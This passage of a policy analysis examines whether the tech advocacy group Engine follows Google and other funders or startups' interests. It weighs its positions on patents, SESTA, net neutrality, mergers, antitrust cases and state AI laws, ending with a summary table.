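Glueck told The Intercept that Oracle had no involvement in the report and had not known that Engine existed. The second claim is a little surprising because Engine had filed a brief in Oracle's case against Google, as Campaign for Accountability mentions. A company's lawyers normally read such briefs, though a lobbyist in Washington might not. There is no evidence that Oracle commissioned the report or saw it in advance, and a general donation to the project wouldn't show that it did either.

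The watchdog criticises Engine's court briefs, including the one in the Oracle case, and complains that groups hide their corporate relationships from judges, but it doesn't tell readers that Oracle funds it. This is a serious omission in a report about undisclosed sponsors, and a reason to check the report's claims before relying on them.

Many of the claims can be checked, whatever the accuser's motive. Lobbying reports and tax returns are public, Google lists Engine among the groups it funds, and the researchers acknowledged Google's money on their cover page. Engine confirmed that Slater had helped, and neither Engine nor Google told The Intercept that the launch email was false. Google's policy office took the replies to Engine's party, and that would be true even if Oracle had funded all of the accusations.

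The watchdog's motive matters more where its claims go beyond its documents. For instance, it suggests, without offering evidence, that Google may use Engine to find young rivals worth buying. It also had a reason to leave out facts that made Engine look less dependent on Google, and the donations from Apple, Facebook and Yelp that Engine described to The Intercept do not appear in its report. In late 2026, a summary by Campaign for Accountability was still online with the original accusations, but without Engine's reply or any mention of Oracle.

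### Directors and lobbyists since 2018

Engine Advocacy's board has changed less than its staff. Its 2024 return, as shown by Siviq, lists five unpaid directors: Samuels, Mendelsohn, Parham, Michael Petricone and Hannah Poteat. Samuels, Parham and Petricone appear in every return from 2018 to 2024, and Mendelsohn in all but one. Ammori last appears in 2019.

Two of the five are former Google employees, and a third is married to one of them. Engine Advocacy discloses the marriage in the return. Mendelsohn had left Google fifteen years earlier, so his old job is poor evidence of the company's influence. The marriage matters more for Engine's internal checks, because the couple holds two of the five votes and one spouse is president.

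Engine Advocacy reports all five directors as independent on its tax return. There, "independent" mainly means that directors take no pay from the organisation and have no large business dealings with it or its affiliates. A director whose employer gives Engine money could still qualify. The return doesn't list the directors' outside jobs, so it doesn't show whether any of them now works for a donor or for another group that Google supports.

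Engine now uses outside lobbyists less. For 2024 Engine Advocacy reported no fees for outside lobbying, and its largest bill for professional services was $28,610, less than a quarter of what Engine used to pay Franklin Square in a year. Its wages for staff other than the executive director rose from $49,067 in 2018 to $280,047 in 2024, according to ProPublica. Some of that increase may come from staff moving off the charity's payroll, but it looks as though Engine now does most of its lobbying itself. The returns don't yet cover 2025 or 2026, when it may have hired a firm again.

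## Whether Engine's policy positions follow its funders or startups

Engine has often taken the same side as Google, and critics treat this as evidence that Google's money shapes its positions. But a group that listened only to startups would also agree with Google about any rule that hurt both. A position is informative only if one explanation predicts it better than the other:

Weight of a position = (chance Engine takes it if it follows Google) ÷ (chance Engine takes it if it follows startups)

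If a bill would expose every website to new lawsuits, a group that followed Google and a group that followed startups would both almost certainly oppose it, so Engine's opposition wouldn't help distinguish between the two. A bill that would help startups at Google's expense would tell us more. If a group that followed Google had a hypothetical 80 percent chance of opposing that bill, and a group that followed startups had a 20 percent chance, Engine's opposition would be four times as likely if it followed Google as if it followed startups. The best evidence therefore comes from bills on which their interests conflict.

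Engine's silence on an issue is harder to interpret, because a group with a handful of staff can't comment on everything. Its silence matters only on issues that are important to startups and close to ones it has spoken about.

Startups also disagree with one another. In its 2025 policy agenda, Engine says it hears "a wide range of positions" from founders. A startup that hopes to sell itself to Google wants different rules from one trying to take Google's customers.

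### Piracy, patents and users' posts

Engine's first campaign was against SOPA and PIPA, two bills from 2011 and 2012 meant to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Google opposed them too, and its policy manager Derek Slater says the company rallied more than seven million users. Engine organised a letter against the bills. Campaign for Accountability says the signers included founders of some of Silicon Valley's largest internet companies, so the letter is weak evidence of what small startups thought. But a small site that hosted users' uploads had less money for lawyers than Google and much the same reason to fear the bills.

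Campaign for Accountability stresses the timing of a 2013 letter in which venture capital firms asked Congress for patent litigation reform. Engine and two allied groups organised the letter, which came days after a consortium backed by Apple and Microsoft sued Google for patent infringement. The timing suited Google, but the letter may have been under way before the lawsuit, and investors had their own reason to want lower legal fees for their startups. Engine later named Apple among its funders, so its donors may have been on both sides of the lawsuit.

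Startups' interests conflict more clearly in a 2026 patent case, *Collision Communications v. Samsung*. Engine joined ACT, a technology trade group, in a brief to preserve a Supreme Court rule under which a patent owner who wins in court does not automatically get an order that stops the infringer from selling. The rule protects startups that are sued for infringement, but it weakens those trying to stop a large company from copying their inventions. That autumn, Engine interviewed two founders, of Modal Motors and Laminar, who discussed why patents matter to startups.

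Critics most often cite Engine's opposition to the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, or SESTA, in 2017–18. The act weakened Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what users post. Engstrom, then Engine's director, testified against the legislation on 3 October 2017. The Intercept places the hearing in the Senate, but the title of his written testimony names a House Judiciary subcommittee. Engine also organised letters to Congress and ran a website that collected opponents' arguments.

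Google opposed SESTA more quietly. Its lobbyist Stewart Jeffries cited Engstrom's statements in a message to congressional staff, and Google cited Engine on its blog. Rick Lane, a lobbyist who helped activists supporting the bill, told The Intercept that Google "did not want to be the public face." Jeffries's message shows that Engine's opposition was useful to Google, but not that Google asked for it. Small websites had their own good reason to oppose the bill, since one lawsuit could ruin them. Senator Ron Wyden similarly argued that the bill would favour large technology companies over startups.

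### Net neutrality

Engine's main evidence of independence comes from the 2014 debate over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Engine wanted regulators to reclassify broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which would have given them stronger powers over providers. The Intercept reports that Google was more muted and that its trade group, the Internet Association, refused to endorse Title II.

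Engine went further than Google on net neutrality, but this was unlikely to offend Google. Google was not campaigning against Title II, and Campaign for Accountability counts stronger net neutrality rules among Google's priorities.

Engine's position conflicted more directly with the interests of T-Mobile and Sprint, because Title II would regulate their networks. In 2018, Engine named both as past funders, but the dates of their gifts are not public. If either was already funding Engine in 2014, Engine opposed a donor on a matter central to the donor's business, which would be better evidence of independence than the comparison with Google.

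### Silence on Google's acquisitions

In 2018 Campaign for Accountability reviewed Engine's website and social media and found nothing about Google's market dominance. Engine had not commented when Google bought the navigation app Waze for almost $1 billion in 2013, or the thermostat maker Nest Labs for $3.2 billion in 2014. The Intercept found no mention of mergers, antitrust or monopoly among Engine's top issues.

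Engine's silence on Waze and Nest would be damaging if it had criticised other companies for buying startups. The watchdog cites Engine's opposition to the merger of Comcast and Time Warner, but that was a deal between two large companies. It also cites Engine's post about Facebook's purchase of Instagram, but the post's web address reads "federal trade commission review of facebook instagram gives pause," which suggests that Engine was uneasy about the government's review rather than the purchase. If so, Engine may have stayed silent on Waze and Nest because it generally likes acquisitions, which explains the silence as well as a wish to protect Google does.

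Engine has since become outspoken on mergers. Engine's *Startup News Digest 04/22/22* (2022) accepted that sound merger enforcement matters to startups but warned regulators against being too restrictive. That October Engine published a research report on the role of acquisitions, and its charity's tax return for the year lists research on the subject. When regulators proposed stricter merger guidelines, Engine's *Startup News Digest 07/21/23* (2023) described them as a threat to startup "exits", the sales or stock market listings through which founders and investors cash out. That September Engine released another report, featuring more than a dozen founders, investors and accelerators, and urged the regulators to revise the guidelines.

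Engine returned to the subject in 2026, with comments on the rules for what companies must tell regulators before a merger. A federal court had thrown out an expanded version of those rules earlier that year, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026).

Some founders do agree with Engine. In a letter about oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Engine quotes Steven Cox, who sold TakeLessons to Microsoft, and Shani Shoham, who sold 21 Labs to Perforce. Both warn against making such sales harder. They know what a sale can do for a company, but founders who sold successfully are a skewed sample. A founder whose business failed after Google bought a rival might disagree.

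### The cases against Google and Meta

The best test came in 2025, when Judge Amit Mehta was deciding on remedies after a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, share data with competitors and end the payments that made it the default search engine. The department had also asked that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but before the trial it instead asked that Google give at least 30 days' notice before making new AI investments or entering collaborations.

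Engine Advocacy supported Google's position against the notice rule in a joint brief with TechNet, a technology trade group, and the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* (Godoy, 2025) reported that Google owned a minority stake in Anthropic worth billions of dollars.

Engine set out its reasons in *Caught in the crossfire of the competition cases*. It told the court that startups often have to close funding deals "within weeks, not months," so a delay could prevent a lawful deal. It also argued that the rule could discourage Google from offering startups cloud discounts and accelerator programmes. Google had similarly said that the original demand to sell its stakes would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence," according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

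The delay would hurt a startup seeking Google's money. But Engine objected that the rule applied to AI companies "regardless of size," and an exemption for small deals would have met much of that objection. Engine did not propose one in its essay, and it took no position there on the data sharing or the default payments, the parts of the case that mattered most to a startup trying to compete with Google in search.

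Y Combinator (2025), an accelerator that has funded more than 5,000 startups, filed a brief on the same day supporting the government's whole package. It wanted Google to open its search index and datasets, and asked the court to stop Google from extending its monopoly into AI tools that answer users' questions. It said investors like itself often hesitate to fund startups in the "kill zone" around a monopolist.

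Y Combinator's brief shows that an organization could support startups without taking Engine's position. But Y Combinator had its own interest in the outcome, because it competes with Google to invest in young companies and would gain if Google invested less. Both sides have since appealed, and the court had not set a date for oral argument by 21 October 2026, when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

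Engine also opposed the FTC's attempt to make Meta undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that companies would buy fewer startups if regulators could reverse deals they had cleared a decade earlier, and it called the FTC's definition of the market "gerrymandered." Meta previously funded Engine. A founder hoping to sell to Meta might well agree with Engine, while one building a rival social network might prefer an independent Instagram.

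### Who gains when a large company buys a startup

Engine says acquisitions account for more than 90 percent of successful startup exits. This explains why founders and investors care about merger rules. But the figure counts only successes, so it leaves out startups that failed because a large company copied their product or bought their competitor.

Research supports parts of both arguments. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) found that startups did not turn to stock market listings when the Biden administration challenged more acquisitions, which supports Engine's claim that founders can't easily replace a blocked sale. On the other side, Y Combinator cites a study that found venture investment in an industry fell by 40 percent after Google or Facebook made a major acquisition there. It also cites an article Wansley co-wrote on how dominant companies co-opt the startups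 that might displace them.

These findings are compatible because blocking a sale can hurt founders who want to sell, while allowing it can hurt those who try to enter the same market later. Engine's essay on the two court cases focuses on the first problem. That focus fits the interests of Google and Meta, but also those of venture investors and founders who hope to sell their companies, so it doesn't show that Google caused Engine to take this position.

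### Bills aimed at large platforms

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) would stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. More than 35 technology companies, including Y Combinator, backed it in January 2022, according to the office of Senator Klobuchar, one of its sponsors. When senators reintroduced it in 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee published support from Proton and Mozilla. Mozilla had once been a member of Engine.

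Engine's own position is unclear. It did not sign ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), although TechNet and ACT did. The competition headlines in Engine's news feed from July 2023 to November 2026 don't mention AICOA or app stores. This doesn't establish that Engine was silent, because its weekly digests may have covered them and the headlines begin after the original fight over the bill.

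Engine opposed California's AB 1776, which would make it easier to sue a single powerful company under state antitrust law. In the spring of 2026 it told legislators that the bill's broad scope and legal uncertainty would harm startups. Small Business Majority (2026) supported the bill, saying that a few dominant companies set the rules for small ones, but that group speaks for small businesses in general, not technology startups in particular. The bill passed the state Assembly by three votes in May, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Assembly Passes AB 1776, Sending Major Antitrust Bill to the Senate* (2026).

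By August the bill had an exemption for small businesses. ACT (2026) still opposed it, arguing that higher costs for large companies would also affect the small developers who use their services. Engine wrote its letter months earlier, so the letter does not show whether the exemption changed Engine's position.

### AI laws

Engine wants one federal rulebook for AI instead of differing state laws. After Congress dropped an attempt to restrain the states, Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* argued for uniform rules. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override burdensome state AI laws, and Engine's *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* called this "a key priority for startups." Engine also welcomed the White House's opposition to a new AI regulator, saying that large companies or other interests might capture one.

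The technology industry praised the same features, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). That general praise doesn't show what Google or Meta wanted on each point. A startup with customers in a dozen states has good reason to want uniform rules, since it has fewer lawyers than Google to track each state's laws.

Engine disagreed with the White House on several matters. It objected to letting copyright owners bargain as a group, and it warned against broad age checks and against writing into law AI companies' voluntary promises to pay for their own power. None of these disagreements clearly put Engine at odds with a large AI developer.

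Liability is a more difficult case. Engine agrees with the White House that states should not punish AI developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. The venture capital firm a16z similarly argues that heavy liability for misuse would leave AI development to the companies "with the deepest pockets." Protecting developers would help a startup that trains its own model. But Engine says most startups build on other companies' models, and these startups could gain or lose. If the maker of a model is protected, an injured customer may sue the startup that used it instead, but a maker that faced more lawsuits might raise its prices or restrict access.

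The interests of Engine's funders and startups conflict less on copyright. Engine opposed California's AB 412, which would make developers track the copyrighted works in their training data, and it filed a brief in the copyright litigation over OpenAI's models. Google and small developers both benefit if they can train models without buying licences, though small developers may need that freedom more because they can't afford them.

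Engine has also argued for open-source AI, saying that startups need to know their tools will remain available. A startup that can download and run a model depends less on companies that sell access to one. Google could lose some customers as a result, but it also releases open models, so Engine's position conflicts only mildly with Google's interests.

Engine has criticized state laws on the most advanced AI models, even though they focus on the largest developers. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026, adding independent audits from 2028. Engine wrote in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that this approach "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else," because it also affects startups that build on their models. Engine thus differed from OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois bill and is not among Engine's known funders.

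Engine's argument depends on how much of a large company's costs its customers end up paying. For a startup that buys services from Google:

Net benefit of a rule = gain from a more open or safer market − costs that Google passes on

A group that looks only at the last term will oppose almost any rule for large companies, whatever exemption small ones receive. Engine estimates neither term in its 2026 essay on state AI laws. For costs, the coalition against AICOA cites an ACT survey in which small technology firms in the EU and UK lost an estimated $109,000 to $375,000 a year from delays to AI models and products. ACT opposes such rules, and the survey doesn't establish what a more open market would be worth.

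Engine's 2026 essays on state AI laws and on the White House plan quote no founders, so they don't show how many startups in its network wanted these laws.

### What each case can show

| Case | Engine's position | Type | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-piracy bills, 2011–12 | Opposed | Shared interest | Almost nothing about whom Engine follows |
| Patent litigation reform, 2013 | Supported | Shared interest | Little, since investors also wanted fewer lawsuits |
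| Patent injunctions, 2026 | Against automatic orders | Conflict among startups | Engine sided with companies that face patent suits |
| Net neutrality, 2014 | Backed Title II | Mild conflict with Google, sharper with mobile carriers | Some independence, more if the carriers were already donors |
| SESTA, 2017–18 | Opposed | Shared interest | Engine was useful to Google, but not that Google directed it |
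| Google's acquisitions before 2018 | None found | Silence | Fits loyalty to Google or a general liking for acquisitions |
| AICOA, 2021–22 and 2026 | Not established | Unknown | Nothing without a statement from Engine |
| Merger guidelines, 2022–23 | Wanted looser rules | Conflict among startups | Engine sided with founders and investors who want to sell |
| Google search remedies, 2025 | Opposed notice of AI deals | Conflict | Engine sided with Google and startups seeking its money, against Y Combinator |
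| Meta's past acquisitions, 2025 | Opposed undoing them | Conflict | Engine sided with Meta and founders who hope to sell |
| California's AB 1776, 2026 | Opposed | Probable conflict | Fits deference to large companies or fear of higher costs for startups |
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2026 | Supported | Shared interest | Little, since uniform rules save startups money too |
| AI developers' liability, 2026 | Wanted limits | Conflict among startups | Little until it is clear who would pay for misuse |
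| Laws for the most advanced AI models, 2026 | Critical | Unclear | Size limits did not remove Engine's concerns |
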